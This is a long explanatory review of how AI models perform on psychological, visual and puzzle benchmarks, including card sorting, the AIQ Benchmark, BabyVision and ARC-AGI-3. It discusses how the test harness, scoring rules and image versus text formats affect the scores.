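Lower scores are better. A model that assigns a 25% probability to each of four options scores log 4, or about 1.386. A model that is certain of the correct answer scores badly whenever people make mistakes, so a bad prediction score is not evidence that a model lacks an ability. The score is also sensitive to rounding. Jev, a commercial decision model, reports probabilities to two decimal places and sometimes gave 0.00 to the option a person chose. Since −log 0 is infinite, Jev's score was infinite on five of the nine prediction tasks.

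### Searching boxes and completing patterns

The March tests included a search game in which the player opens boxes until they find a hidden counter. The counter then moves to a box that has not held it before, and the game continues until every box has held it. The harder version has 12 boxes and two kinds of counter, for 24 finds in all. The score is the share of counters found, multiplied by one minus the rate of avoidable errors, such as reopening a box the player already knows is empty. A player who finds every counter but makes avoidable errors on 10 of 80 guesses scores 0.875.

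People taking this test normally have to remember which boxes they have opened, but the models got a full record of earlier moves. Haznitrama and colleagues therefore tested 11 young adults both with and without such a record. The adults averaged 0.981 with it and 0.900 without it. The fair comparison for the models is the higher score, because the record removes much of the difficulty that psychologists had built into the test.

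The table gives results for the harder versions of the search game and card sorting, and accuracy on Raven's matrices, the pattern puzzles used in the ten-ability battery. In the search game and card sorting, people had the same record of moves as the models. Raven's matrices involve no record of moves, and the human accuracy figure for them comes from an earlier study.

| | Search, text | Search, pictures | Card sorting, text | Card sorting, pictures | Raven's matrices, pictures |
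|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| People | 0.970 | 0.957 | 0.825 | 0.813 | 81% |
| GPT-5 | 1.000 | 0.631 | 0.815 | 0.794 | 28% |
| Gemini 3 Pro | 1.000 | 0.793 | 0.776 | 0.806 | 40% |
| Claude Sonnet 4 | 0.866 | 0.005 | 0.773 | 0.710 | 22% |
| Grok 4.1 Fast | 0.983 | 0.005 | 0.825 | 0.077 | 10% |
| Qwen3-VL-235B | 0.760 | 0.135 | 0.233 | 0.071 | 49% |

GPT-5 and Gemini 3 Pro made no avoidable errors in the text version of the search game, but they made many when the boxes appeared only in a picture. When GPT-5 got text as well as the picture, its score rose from 0.631 to 0.989, so its trouble seems more likely to have been reading the boxes' positions from the picture than keeping track of them. Haznitrama and colleagues conclude that people struggle to remember, while models struggle to work with information they already have. That does not fit the strongest models well, because the text version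 requires the same tracking of boxes and they did it perfectly.

Some of the lowest scores have little to do with memory. In the picture version, a player has to answer with the coordinates of a box. In the harder game, Grok 4.1 Fast used about 100 of its 144 guesses on places with no box. GLM 4.6V scored zero on the easier picture game because nearly all of its replies contained no answer the software could read. Results also varied between runs. Gemini 2.5 Pro averaged 0.41 over three runs of the easier picture game, with a standard deviation of 0.38, so a single run would have been unreliable.

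The pattern puzzles also came in a text version, built from strings of letters, digits and symbols. With multiple-choice answers, the nine people who took it got 43% right, while GPT-5 got 54%. People did far better than every model on the picture version. However, the two versions use different puzzles. A text puzzle might depend on the number of vowels in each string, which has no equivalent in a picture of shapes. The comparison therefore doesn't show how much of the models' poor performance on the picture version came from the pictures.

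### Mistakes with everything in view

In the CogBattery experiments, models made many mistakes even when all the information was there as text. In the 2-back test, for example, letters appear one at a time, and the player has to report a match whenever the current letter is the same as the one two places earlier. People wrongly reported a match for 7% of ordinary non-matching letters, and models did so for 33%. The earlier letters were still visible and numbered, so the models could not have forgotten them.

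The way the models had to answer may explain part of this. Only three of the 54 could reason before answering, and only those three beat people at telling true matches from letters that had appeared recently but in the wrong place. All three were fairly small, with 4 to 14 billion parameters (the adjustable numbers in the network), so size does not explain their success. Among the nine models with at least 27 billion parameters, none of which reasoned first, false matches were still 35 points more common than in people. Three models are not many, but the pattern suggests that forcing an immediate answer can produce a low 2-back score.

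Results differed on the Stroop test, in which people see a color word printed in a different color, such as "red" in blue ink, and have to name the ink color. The text version uses a written color label instead of ink. Conflict between the word and the color lowered human accuracy from 98% to 93%, and the average accuracy of 54 models from 93% to 56%. That average mostly reflects the smaller models. In the nine largest, the effect of the conflict was only about 4 points bigger than in people, a difference within the margin of error.

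Hou and colleagues also asked models how confident they were in their answers to general knowledge questions. They measured how often a correct answer came with higher confidence than an incorrect one, where 0.5 is chance and 1 is perfect. People scored 0.714 and models 0.573. The researchers also read the probability that each model gave to each answer option before it replied. For the 41 models with enough usable data, these probabilities scored 0.763, slightly better than people. The models' stated confidence therefore left out much of the information in these probabilities about which answers were likely to be wrong.

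A betting task gave an even more misleading result. After each answer, the model wagered one or two sweets on being right. Thirty-seven models always made the same bet, including Gemma 3 27B, which always bet one sweet although 87% of its answers were correct. When the researchers offered the bets as options A and B and then swapped the letters, 30 of 51 models chose the same letter at least 90% of the time. These models were mostly choosing by letter, so their bets are very weak evidence of their confidence.

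Small changes in presentation also affected results on a test of reasoning about other people's beliefs. The test uses stories in which, for example, someone does not know that an object has moved. Between 16 and 34 of the 54 models answered all 14 main questions correctly, depending on how the researchers presented them.

### Conflicting results on card sorting

The studies seem to disagree most about the Wisconsin Card Sorting Test, the hidden-rule task from the ten-ability battery. In the March version, a rule is complete after five correct choices in a row, and the score for that rule is five divided by the number of guesses it took. A player usually guesses wrong at least once on each new rule, so even excellent players score only about 5/6, or 0.83.

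GPT-5, Gemini 3 Pro, Gemini 2.5 Pro and Claude Sonnet 4 came close to the human results, scoring between 0.71 and 0.86 in every version, with text or pictures. An earlier paper, *Visual Large Language Models Exhibit Human-Level Cognitive Flexibility* (2025), had reached a similar conclusion. The other six models did much worse with pictures than with text. On the easier version, Grok 4.1 Fast scored 0.84 with text and 0.11 with pictures, although the rules it had to learn were the same.

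These results are hard to reconcile with GPT-5's zero in the ten-ability battery, where passing required fewer than 15 errors. In the harder text version from March, GPT-5 completed all eight rules with roughly eight errors. The two versions may have differed in length, format or harness. Whatever the reason, the zero was weak evidence that GPT-5 could not adapt to a new rule.

None of the *S1CogBench* percentages is comparable with the March scores, because in this version the rule changes at the points where it changed for the original participant, whether or not the model has worked out the current rule. The seven open models chose correctly 25% to 32% of the time and Jev 28.5%, when guessing would give 25%. The 75 people whose sessions the models replayed got 50%, and a simple learning formula that Hou fitted to 300 other people got only 49%.

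Scores also depend on the kind of model. On 74 choices taken from two participants, Claude 5.5 models that could reason before answering were right 64% to 66% of the time, compared with 19% to 43% for the open models. The sample is small and the Claude models gave their answers in a different way, but the result shows that the text version contains enough information to learn from. The low scores come from small, fast models, so they are not evidence about frontier models.

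The software for CLM, one of the open models, cut off the end of long inputs, sometimes including the question. This affected 66% of its card-sorting calls. Hou ran CLM again, cutting the beginning instead. The scores changed, but every comparison with guessing came out the same way. For example, CLM's predictions of people's card choices were still worse than guessing, so losing the question does not fully explain its poor results.

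None of the open models predicted people's choices well either. Minitaur, a model trained on data from psychology experiments, did best, with a prediction score of 1.344. This means it typically gave the person's actual choice a probability of 26%, compared with 25% for guessing and 43% for the fitted formula. Nox had the highest accuracy of the open models when each used its own method of choosing, but its predictions of people's choices were worse than guessing.

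Clinicians often count perseverative errors, where someone sticks to a rule after learning that it is wrong. A low count normally suggests flexible thinking. Laya, another of the small models, made these errors on 15% of its turns, about half as often as the more accurate Llama 3.1 8B, but mainly because it hardly followed any rule. Random guessing produces them on 17% of turns.

### Which findings apply to newer models

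Models did much worse with pictures than with text in both the Wechsler results and the March tests. The gap was smaller in the best of the newer models, at least on some tasks. GPT-5 and Gemini 3 Pro sorted cards from pictures about as well as people but still did badly on Raven's matrices. They were also the only models in the March tests that did worse on the same versions of the search and card-sorting tasks as people did. For the other eight, agreement with people on which versions were harder was close to zero or negative.

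The evidence on whether reasoning before answering helps is mixed. Models that did so scored best on the 2-back test, but Haznitrama and colleagues found that switching reasoning off improved four models' scores on the multiple-choice text puzzles. They suspect that long chains of reasoning made the wrong options more distracting. They also switched reasoning off for Claude Sonnet 4 in all the pattern puzzles, because the model kept reaching its output limit before answering. Its 22% on the picture puzzles therefore applies only to the model with reasoning off.

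Even digit span tests gave conflicting results. The models in *Strong Memory, Weak Control* could repeat 50 digits, while those in CogBattery averaged only 75% accuracy on nine. The CogBattery models averaged 61% when repeating three digits backwards, compared with 96% for people. CogBattery included models with as few as 0.36 billion parameters, so its averages are a poor guide to the best models of the time.

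Hou and colleagues tested no closed models, which excludes the leading systems from OpenAI, Anthropic and Google. The March tests included some of those systems, but only 2025 versions. The most recent models in any of these studies are the Claude 5.5 models in *S1CogBench*, which were run on only some of the tasks because of the cost.

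## Comparing the same problem in words and in pictures

Models did much worse with pictures than with text in the clinical tests, but the pattern puzzles differed between the two formats. Matched items avoid this mismatch by presenting the same problem once as text and once as an image, with the same logic and answer options. If a model solves the text version but fails the image version, it can do the reasoning, so its weakness must be in reading the picture or in passing what it read to the part of the model that reasons. If it fails both versions, the tester learns little about its vision.

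### One balance-scale problem in both forms

Galatzer-Levy and colleagues, who gave models the Wechsler subtests, included matched problems about balance scales in their own AIQ Benchmark. One of the harder text items describes three balanced scales:

- 3 pink hearts balance 1 red rectangle and 1 blue triangle.
- 2 red rectangles balance 2 green squares and 1 pink heart.
- 3 green squares balance 1 pink heart and 1 blue triangle.

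The model has to say what would balance 5 red rectangles. The options are 2 hearts and 3 triangles, 5 squares, 5 squares and 1 triangle, 2 squares and 1 triangle, or 4 hearts. With a letter for the weight of each shape, the scales become three equations:

3H = R + T
2R = 2S + H
3S = H + T

The three equations determine only the ratios between the four unknown weights, but those are enough to find the answer. The top equation gives T = 3H − R. Substituting that into the bottom one gives S = (4H − R)/3, and substituting that into the middle one gives 8R = 11H. If a heart weighs 8 units, a rectangle weighs 11, a triangle 13 and a square 7. Five rectangles weigh 55, and so do 2 hearts and 3 triangles (16 + 39). The other options weigh 35, 48, 27 and 32.

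When the same problem is given as a drawing, the model has to find the scales, tell the shapes apart and count the shapes on each tray before it can do any algebra. One miscount can make the answer wrong. If the model counts one green square instead of two on the middle scale, that equation becomes 2R = S + H, and hearts, rectangles and squares all come out equally heavy. Five rectangles would then balance five squares, which is one of the wrong options. The model would be marked wrong even though it did the algebra correctly, and only its result on the text version would show that it could reason.

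### The AIQ Benchmark

The Wechsler scores had bunched at the top and bottom of the scale, so Galatzer-Levy and colleagues wrote new items that go well beyond human limits. The benchmark has nine subtests and 428 items, all multiple choice. The vocabulary test has 184 items. In four tests of 18 items each, the model has to match, reverse or sort strings of 2 to 1,600 digits or letters. Two algebra tests have 39 items each, one in text and the other in pictures, and another test has 45 visual patterns to complete. In the last 49 items, the model has to identify what is missing from a picture, such as a nose or the straps of a backpack. Software generated most of the material, but for the missing-part items the researchers made pictures with an image generator and then erased something by hand.

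The table gives the percentage of correct answers for six of Google's Gemini models, a Flash and a Pro version from each of three generations.

| Subtest | Flash 1.5 | Pro 1.5 | Flash 2.5 | Pro 2.5 | Flash 3.0 | Pro 3.1 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Vocabulary | 96 | 97 | 98 | 98 | 98 | 99 |
| Algebra, text | 46 | 62 | 87 | 90 | 95 | 97 |
| Matching digits | 67 | 72 | 94 | 100 | 100 | 100 |
| Reversing digits | 39 | 56 | 67 | 89 | 100 | 100 |
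| Sorting digits | 61 | 72 | 72 | 100 | 100 | 100 |
| Sorting letters and digits | 50 | 78 | 94 | 100 | 100 | 100 |
| Pattern completion | 29 | 36 | 53 | 62 | 84 | 80 |
| Algebra, pictures | 31 | 28 | 69 | 69 | 92 | 97 |
| Missing parts | 53 | 55 | 53 | 63 | 69 | 80 |

Gemini 1.5 Pro solved 24 of the 39 algebra problems when they were given as text but only 11 when they were given as pictures. Random guessing among the five options would get about 8. Gemini 2.5 Pro solved 35 in text and 27 in pictures, and Gemini 3.1 Pro solved 38 in each format. The test no longer shows a gap, but with so few problems and a nearly perfect score, it could easily miss a small one.

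The two versions also match less closely than those in the worked example. They share a mathematical framework, but the picture version includes fractions of shapes. The published accuracies are totals for each version, so they don't show whether a model failed the picture versions of problems it had solved in text.

The researchers also tested six OpenAI models, from o1-mini to GPT-5.4, and found similarly uneven progress in visual reasoning. Two of them, o1-mini and o3-mini, could not accept images, so the visual comparison covers only the other four. The benchmark uses Gemini 1.5 Flash as its reference instead of a sample of people. Without human scores, it is hard to know whether 80% on missing parts is poor, or whether some pictures have more than one reasonable answer.

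### What an odds ratio above 50 means

To compare the six Gemini models across the whole benchmark, Galatzer-Levy and colleagues fitted a statistical model that allows for some subtests and items being harder than others. If *p* is the chance of a correct answer, the model is:

log(*p* / (1 − *p*)) = constant + version effect + subtest effect + item effect

The odds of a correct answer are *p* / (1 − *p*), so a 50% chance means odds of 1 and a 90% chance means odds of 9. The version effect for Gemini 3.1 Pro relative to 1.5 Flash was 3.95, which gives an odds ratio of *e*^3.95, or about 52 (95% confidence interval 27 to 101).

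With an odds ratio of 52, if Gemini 1.5 Flash had a 50% chance of getting an item right, Gemini 3.1 Pro would have a 98% chance. On a harder item, where 1.5 Flash had a 10% chance, 3.1 Pro would have about an 85% chance, so the ratio does not mean that 3.1 Pro was 52 times as likely to be right.

The formula gives each version a single effect for all nine subtests, so the odds ratio shows how much the models improved overall but not whether they improved evenly. The table shows that the improvement was uneven. Calculated from the raw totals, the odds of a correct answer between 1.5 Flash and 3.1 Pro rose 44-fold for algebra in text, 86-fold for algebra in pictures, and only about 3.5-fold for missing parts. The algebra figures are unstable, because a second error by 3.1 Pro would roughly halve either of them. Even so, they do not fit the researchers' conclusion that performance improved much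 more slowly on the picture version. That conclusion was correct up to Gemini 2.5 Pro but not for the Gemini 3 models.

### Reading a picture and using what it contains

A model may do worse on pictures than on text because it misreads them or because it fails to use what it has read. Researchers can separate these causes by turning a written problem into an image of the same words, which leaves no shapes to interpret. In *VisTIRA* (2026), GPT-5 solved 80% of 5,000 mathematics problems given as text and 74% of the same problems given as images. The open model Qwen2.5-VL-7B lost 5 points, while two smaller models from the next generation, Qwen3-VL, lost 1 or 2 points on a sample of 814 problems.

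*Seeing Isn't Enough* (2026) adds a third condition, in which the model first transcribes the image and then solves the problem from its own transcript. That splits the loss in two:

Text score − image score = (text score − transcript score) + (transcript score − image score)

A model that misreads the words will score lower on the transcript than on the original text, while one that reads them correctly but reasons badly from an image will score lower on the image than on the transcript. The models in this experiment could recover the problem from the image and could solve it as text, but they did worse when they worked directly from the image, so for written problems much of the weakness comes after the model has read the problem.

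*VISTA-Bench* (2026) found a similar pattern. When its questions appeared as images of text, the open model Ovis2.5-9B lost only 1 point on perception questions, but 9 on reasoning questions and 16 on questions that combined pictures with knowledge. If the model had only misread words, its scores would probably have dropped more evenly across question types.

*TokenSwap* (2026) replaced words in a question with pictures of the things they named. One replacement lowered accuracy by 13.5 percentage points, and further replacements increased the loss to around 20 points. Adding blank white images to the original text changed accuracy by no more than a point, so the extra length did not cause the loss. The loss was smaller for models that reasoned before answering, but changing the prompt did not reduce it.

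*Same Task, Different Circuits* (2025) compared the internal components that models used for equivalent tasks, such as counting the bananas in a picture and counting the word "banana" in a list. On average, the two versions of a task shared only 18% of their components. Models process input in a series of layers, and image information came to resemble text information only in the later ones. When the researchers copied these later image representations back into earlier layers, the performance gap between pictures and text narrowed without any training. This suggests that some of the image information reached a usable form too late.

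### Tests of basic vision

Matched items, which pose the same problem in words and in pictures, work only for problems that can be written as text. Many visual abilities, such as following one line through a tangle, can't be tested well in text, so researchers compare models directly with people.

*Visual Language Models show widespread visual deficits on neuropsychological tests* (2025) reports how GPT-4o, Claude 3.5 Sonnet and Gemini 1.5 Pro performed on 51 tests in late 2024. Of these, 29 came from batteries that clinicians and researchers use to assess people's vision, and 22 came from experimental psychology. Clinicians usually treat a score more than two standard deviations below the healthy average as a sign of impairment. GPT-4o and Claude 3.5 Sonnet each scored below that threshold on 18 of the 50 tests for which the researchers could calculate it, and Gemini 1.5 Pro did so on 16.

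The models recognized objects, letters and shapes from outlines or silhouettes about as well as people or better. They had much more trouble with overlapping shapes and with comparing the lengths of lines or the sizes of circles. The clinical cutoff can exaggerate some of these deficits. If almost every healthy adult gets nearly full marks on a test, the standard deviation is tiny and a few mistakes count as an impairment. But the cutoff doesn't explain why all three models did worse than chance on two tests of hidden or partly covered shapes.

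*BabyVision* (Chen, Xie and colleagues, 2026) contains 388 questions based on skills that children develop early, such as tracing lines, finding identical figures and counting stacked blocks. Sixteen adults with at least a bachelor's degree averaged 94.1%. The best model, Gemini 3 Pro Preview, averaged 49.7% over three runs, followed by GPT-5.2 with 34.4%. Claude Opus 4.5 scored 14.2%. No model got more than 21% of the block-counting questions right, while the adults got all of them.

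The researchers also report that Gemini 3 Pro Preview scored about 20 points below six-year-olds and that most of the other models did worse than three-year-olds. The children came from a single school, with 20 in each age group, and answered only 20 of the 388 questions, so a 20-point gap is just four questions. The comparison with adults, who answered all 388, is much more reliable.

These scores were soon out of date. In July 2026, Kimi, the AI brand of the Chinese company Moonshot, published BabyVision scores for models that could also run Python code. Claude Fable 5 reached 90.5%, GPT-5.6 Sol 88.9% and Kimi's own K3 85.7%. Some of the gain may come from the code, which could let a model enlarge or measure part of an image. On ZeroBench, another visual test that Kimi reported, Python raised Fable 5's score from 23% to 46% and had a similar effect on the other models. The BabyVision questions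 had also been public since January, so developers could have trained models on them or on similar puzzles. On PerceptionBench, Kimi's in-house test of basic perception, GPT-5.6 Sol scored highest, at 59.7%, but there is no human score for comparison.

Other tests from 2026 still show very large gaps between people and models. *An Exam for Active Observers* (2026) has 85 items in 17 tasks, some of which require scanning a whole image to count its separate regions or the faces in it. Three people averaged 96.1%. GPT-5.5 got 10.6%, and Claude Fable 5, despite its high BabyVision score with Python, got 3.5%. GPT-5.5 solved two items without seeing the image, so only a few of its nine correct answers may have been luck. A zero on one five-item task means little, but GPT-5.5 got zero on 11 of the 17 tasks.

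In *Limits of Spatial Imagery Reasoning in Frontier LLM Models* (2026), GPT-5.2 scored 50% on a test of spatial imagery, compared with about 79% for people and 36% for the best model in the original study. More recent models have done well on a harder kind of image, the specialized professional charts in the Chartography test. Surge AI's *DAYJOB* page lists scores of 71.6% for Gemini 4 Argon, 71% for GPT-6 Astra and 45% for GPT-5.6 Sol. The chart questions also require knowledge of the field, so these scores do not measure vision alone.

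### Architecture or training data

Galatzer-Levy and colleagues interpret the gap between words and pictures as a sign of a limit in the models' design. They speculate that the models lack a way to build and consult an integrated representation of the world, much as the brain's hippocampus supports mental maps. If so, more data and computing power might not be enough to close the gap. They also mention that the models may instead have had too little suitable visual training.

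Chen and colleagues make a more specific argument about architecture. They believe that models translate an image into something like language before reasoning about it, and so lose details that are hard to put into words, such as the exact curve of an edge. They call this the "verbalization bottleneck". In one of their examples, a model described a tangled line step by step and switched to the wrong line at a crossing.

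That behaviour fits their theory, but a model that had misread the crossing could have written the same description. They also asked image generators to draw their answers, which should have removed the need for words. The best generator got 18.3% right, and none solved any of the mazes or traced any connecting line correctly. Image generators are different models with their own weaknesses, so this result doesn't refute the theory, but it doesn't support it either.

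One possible cause is the training data. Storrs, one of the researchers who ran the clinical vision tests, points out in the University of Auckland's *Blindspots in AI vision revealed in study* (2026) that the captions models learn from often name objects but seldom describe the exact size, shape and position of lines. That would explain why models recognize a bicycle but misjudge which of two lines is longer. *KidVis* (2026), a test of tasks suited to six- and seven-year-olds, found a related problem. Models often reported details that would be biologically correct but were not in the picture, as though information from training had overridden the image.

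Training experiments are stronger evidence than either argument because they change the data but not the architecture. In *Reading, Not Thinking* (2026), researchers took the reasoning a model had written for text problems and trained the model to produce it from images of the same problems. After this light training, the model did at least as well with images as with text. So for written problems, the gap did not come from a fixed limit of the architecture.

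The result may not carry over to shapes and lines. Chen and colleagues trained a small open model, Qwen3-VL-8B, on 1,400 puzzles like those in BabyVision, and its score rose from 13.1% to 17.9%. Its accuracy on completing flat patterns rose from 23% to 45%, but its score for visual tracking, which includes mazes and tangled lines, fell from 10.8% to 9.6%. Chen and colleagues think tracking did not improve because it is the hardest of these skills to put into words. The 1,400 examples, spread over many kinds of puzzle, may also have been too few.

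The steady gains between Gemini generations also count against the architectural claim. Galatzer-Levy and colleagues describe visual-perceptual organization as "largely stagnant", but accuracy on missing parts rose from 53% to 80%, mostly after Gemini 2.5 Flash. Ordinary development therefore raised the scores substantially within about two years. This doesn't prove that training data was the cause, since Google could have changed the models' design as well as their training.

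Progress has been less steady elsewhere. On the hidden targets in *GestaltBench*, GPT-4o averaged 21.6%, GPT-5.1 22.3% and the newer GPT-5.5 only 15.6%. Gemini 3.5 Flash scored just 3 points higher overall than Gemini 2.5 Flash, because it gained more than 30 points on two types of image but lost 33 on another. Architecture may therefore still limit how well models combine scattered visual cues and trace lines, although it no longer explains the algebra results well. A stronger test would train one model, with its design unchanged, on far more tracing problems than Chen and colleagues used.

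## Changing the test conditions while keeping the model

Testers can change what a model can remember or use during a test instead of changing the model itself through training. The clearest example from 2026 is ARC-AGI-3, the set of game-like puzzles where GPT-6 Astra's score depended heavily on the harness.

### Games without instructions

The ARC Prize Foundation released ARC-AGI-3 in March 2026 and described it in a technical paper, *ARC-AGI-3* (2026). It consists of 135 games, each with at least six levels. The player sees a 64-by-64 grid of cells in up to 16 colors. On each turn the player can press one of up to five keys, click on a cell or undo the last move, depending on the game. Nobody explains what the keys do, what the shapes are or how to win. Nothing moves between turns, so reflexes don't help.

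In the game tu93, for example, the player has to find a way through a maze with guards and moving patrols, and must work out how each of them behaves. The first level of a game is usually easy and shows the basic idea, while later levels combine several rules. A player who gets stuck can restart the level, but the restart counts as an action and cannot take the player back to an earlier level, as *Do Coding Agents Need Executable World Models, Simplification, and Verification* (2026) explains.

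The designers tried to keep out anything a player could know from elsewhere. The games contain no letters, numbers or recognizable pictures such as keys and flowers, and green never means "go". The designers do assume that the player understands objects, simple geometry, gravity and the idea that some things pursue goals.

The foundation published 25 of the games as a demonstration. It uses 55 harder "semi-private" games to test commercial models and another 55 for its annual competition. Scores on the public games are therefore not directly comparable with scores on the other two sets.

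### How people set the standard

The foundation recruited 486 members of the public in San Francisco and watched them play 414 candidate games. Each person received $115 to $140 for a 90-minute session and $5 for every game they solved. About ten people tried each game, and the foundation kept a game only if at least two of them completed every level on their first attempt.

ARC Prize's summary, that people can solve 100% of the games, is true of people as a group, but a typical player does much worse. People finished 145 of 342 attempts at the public games, or 42%, according to ARC Prize's *Measuring Human Performance on ARC-AGI-3*. All ten people who played r11l finished it, but only two of 12 finished sp80.

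The score depends on how many actions a player needs. For each level, the foundation uses the median number of actions among the people who completed it as the human baseline. With an even number of people, it takes the higher of the middle two counts. Players who gave up don't affect the baseline, and on the last level of sp80 only two people's results determine it.

If *h* is the human baseline and *a* is the number of actions the model took, then:

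Level score = (*h* / *a*)², up to a maximum of 1.15

The formula in the technical paper applies the limit before squaring, which would allow scores up to 132%. But the paper's text and the official scoring software both set the maximum at 115%, according to *VISTA* (2026).

Suppose the human baseline for a level is 20 actions. A model that finishes in 25 actions scores (20/25)², or 64%. Finishing in 40 actions earns 25%, and finishing in 18 earns the maximum of 115%. To save money, the foundation stops official runs at five times the baseline, which is 100 actions here. A model that finishes on its hundredth action gets 4%, and a slower one gets zero.

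A game's score is an average in which level 1 counts once, level 2 twice, level 3 three times and so on. It can't exceed the weighted share of levels completed. In a six-level game the weights add up to 21, so a model that matches the baseline on the first three levels and then gets stuck scores 6/21, or 29%. If it needs twice as many actions as the baseline on each of those levels, it scores 7%.

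These rules push weak results towards zero. A model that completed only the first level of a six-level game, using twice as many actions as a human, would score about 1.2% for that game. If it did the same in a third of the games and scored zero in the rest, its total would be 0.4%. The best models of March 2026 scored between 0.1% and 0.5%. We can tell from such totals that a model rarely got far, but very little about how much it had worked out.

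In *momom2's Shortform*, the pseudonymous forum user momom2 complains that the metric penalizes any result below the human level and hides any result above it. The complaint is partly justified. OpenAI's *How enabling two settings tripled our scores on the ARC-AGI-3 benchmark* (2026) estimates from the recorded games that the average human tester would score 48% on the public set. A model that scores 48% therefore plays about as well as the average tester, not half as well.

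### What the harness threw away

The first scores looked like a simple failure to reason. The foundation studied 160 runs by GPT-5.5 and Claude Opus 4.7, which had both scored below 1%, and found three recurring reasoning errors, according to The Decoder's *Even the latest AI models make three systematic reasoning errors*. When GPT-5.6 Sol scored 7.8% in July, The Algorithmic Bridge's *OpenAI GPT-5.6* called the figure scandalous.

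OpenAI found it puzzling, because the same model had solved the cycle double cover conjecture, a long-standing problem in mathematics, and had completed the video game Pokémon FireRed. Its staff looked at how the foundation's standard harness handled each move:

1. The harness sent the model the current grid as text, along with a record of earlier moves.
2. The model reasoned privately about what to do, then replied with an action and sometimes a brief note.
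3. The harness carried out the action and kept the reply, but discarded the private reasoning.
4. Once the conversation exceeded 175,000 characters, the harness also deleted the oldest messages.

Suppose a model suspects that a red square opens a door, and plans to test this by pushing the square to the left. On the next turn it can see that it pushed the square, but unless it wrote down why, it has to work out the theory again from the grid. The deletions made this harder. Each grid has 4,096 cells, so even at one character per cell, 175,000 characters hold at most 42 grids. A person needs about 50 actions to finish level 6 of the public game vc33, so a model playing that level could lose the record of its first moves before finishing.

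OpenAI changed two settings. The first, retained reasoning, keeps the model's private reasoning in the conversation from one move to the next. The second, compaction, replaces a conversation that has grown too long with a summary instead of cutting off the beginning. OpenAI trains its models with both settings and uses them in ChatGPT and in Codex, its coding product.

On the public games, GPT-5.6 Sol's score rose from 13.3% to 38.3%, and the model produced about a sixth as much text. It now completed all six levels of one game in which no frontier model on the official leaderboard had passed the first. OpenAI found that the model spent less time thinking before each move because it no longer had to interpret the game from the beginning every time.

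The model and the games were the same in both runs, so this is good evidence that the standard harness lowered the score. OpenAI gave a figure only for the two settings together, so it's unclear how much each contributed. The result also weakens the conclusion people drew from the recorded runs, because when a model keeps abandoning a correct theory, it is hard to tell whether the model is reasoning badly or the harness has deleted the theory.

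Even with better settings, Sol scored 38.3%, about ten points below OpenAI's own estimate for the average human tester.

### GPT-6 Astra with both harnesses

In September 2026 the foundation ran its own, larger comparison on the semi-private games. It tested GPT-6 Astra with the standard harness, which carries forward whatever notes the model writes, and with the Provider Adapter, which retains private reasoning and uses compaction. ARC Prize's *OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra on ARC-AGI-3* gives the results for six levels of reasoning effort, which controls how much the model reasons before it answers.

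| Reasoning effort | Score, standard harness | Score, Provider Adapter | Cost, standard harness | Cost, Provider Adapter |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Maximum | 62.7% | 98.6% | $26,098 | $17,332 |
| Extra high | 59.3% | 98.4% | $37,317 | $18,147 |
| High | 54.8% | 99.9% | $40,705 | $18,817 |
| Medium | 38.6% | 98.4% | $48,090 | $19,285 |
| Low | 17.5% | 98.0% | $38,166 | $21,298 |
| None | 35.2% | 96.7% | $49,791 | $23,457 |

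The widely quoted 62.7% and 99.9% are the best results in each column, but they come from different levels of effort. The gap between the columns is 36 points at maximum effort and 80 points at low effort. With the adapter, the amount of reasoning hardly mattered. Astra with the adapter and no reasoning scored 34 points higher than Astra with the standard harness at maximum effort.

In the standard column, Astra scored twice as high with no reasoning effort as with low effort, which fits OpenAI's explanation. A model with no private reasoning has to do any working in its visible reply, which the harness keeps. At low effort, it may do some of that work privately and then lose it. ARC Prize does not explain the result this way, and one pair of scores can't establish that this is the cause.

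The bottom row also suggests that retained reasoning does not explain all of the improvement. If Astra had little or no private reasoning to retain at that setting, something else must account for most of the rise from 35.2% to 96.7%. The obvious candidate is how the adapter handles long conversations, but the foundation did not test the two features separately.

The adapter was also cheaper at every level of effort. On games that Astra solved with both harnesses at the same effort, it used 49% fewer tokens and was about 3.7 times as fast with the adapter. With either harness, Astra still cost far more than people did. The best run with the adapter averaged about $340 a game over 55 games, compared with about $13 for each game a human participant attempted.

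At maximum effort with the adapter, Astra used 51.7% fewer actions per level than the human baseline on average, so it did not win by trying everything. The foundation found that once a frontier model understood how a game worked, it usually played about as efficiently as a person. The foundation had expected models that solved the games to need many more actions than people.

### Harnesses built for the games, and games turned into text

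Retained reasoning and compaction are general settings that are useful for any long task. Other researchers wrote harnesses specifically for ARC-AGI-3, and their results are harder to interpret.

A team at Duke University built a harness that let a model run code to search its record of past moves. Before the launch, the foundation tried it with Claude Opus 4.6 on games the team had not seen. With the harness, the model's score rose from 0% to 97.1% on a variant of tr87 but stayed at 0% on bp35. The *ARC-AGI-3* paper concludes that the model could read the grids and send valid moves, so neither was the obstacle, and that success with a specially built harness did not carry over to other games. Two games are weak evidence for the second conclusion, especially since bp35 is also unusually hard for people. Only two of 14 players finished it, compared with six of 12 for tr87.

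In *Frontier Models with Our Harness Achieve ~99% on ARC-AGI-3 Public*, Zeng, Wang and colleagues built a harness in which models write each game's rules as a program, check the program's predictions against what happened, and use it to plan. In July 2026, Claude Opus 4.8 and Fable 5 together reached 99% on the public games. GPT-5.6 Sol reached 95%, far above the 38.3% it got with OpenAI's two settings. But the researchers reran any game that scored below 80, replacing Opus 4.8 with Fable 5 or running Sol at a higher effort, and kept the better result. The games were also public while they designed the harness. Because the games are public, the foundation does not put scores on them on its official leaderboard, and it has released a program that gets 100% on them by replaying human moves.

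A competition entry avoided the second problem because the organizers kept the test games hidden. In *No Silver Bullets for Top-Ranked ARC-AGI-2 & 3 Agents*, Frieder (2026) ran an open model without internet access on a single graphics card. The agent saved confirmed rules, rejected theories and useful bits of code in files, which it could still read after its context window filled up and was reset. It scored 75.56% on the competition's public leaderboard. Frieder credits many design and training choices for the result, so it doesn't isolate the effect of the files, but it shows that a system can learn an unfamiliar game through written notes, without changing the model's weights during play.

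*DiG-bench* (2026) tested how much of the difficulty was visual and spatial by turning five of the public games into short strings of text, keeping the logic as close to the original as possible. Gemini 3.1 Pro completed every level of all five, although it had scored only 0.4% on the official semi-private games. This suggests that a good deal of the difficulty was visual and spatial. However, some of the original puzzles depend on space in ways that text can't reproduce, so the text versions may be easier. Short strings also take up much less room than grids of 4,096 cells, so a model could keep more of its history in its context.

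### One interface for everyone, or each provider's own

ARC Prize and OpenAI disagree about which of these conditions gives the right score. The foundation thinks a truly general system should not need special help with a new task. It compares the official test to a person walking into the testing center for the first time. Its standard harness supplies everything needed to solve a game and leaves the model to decide what to write down. Because every provider's models use the same interface, the foundation can compare them directly.

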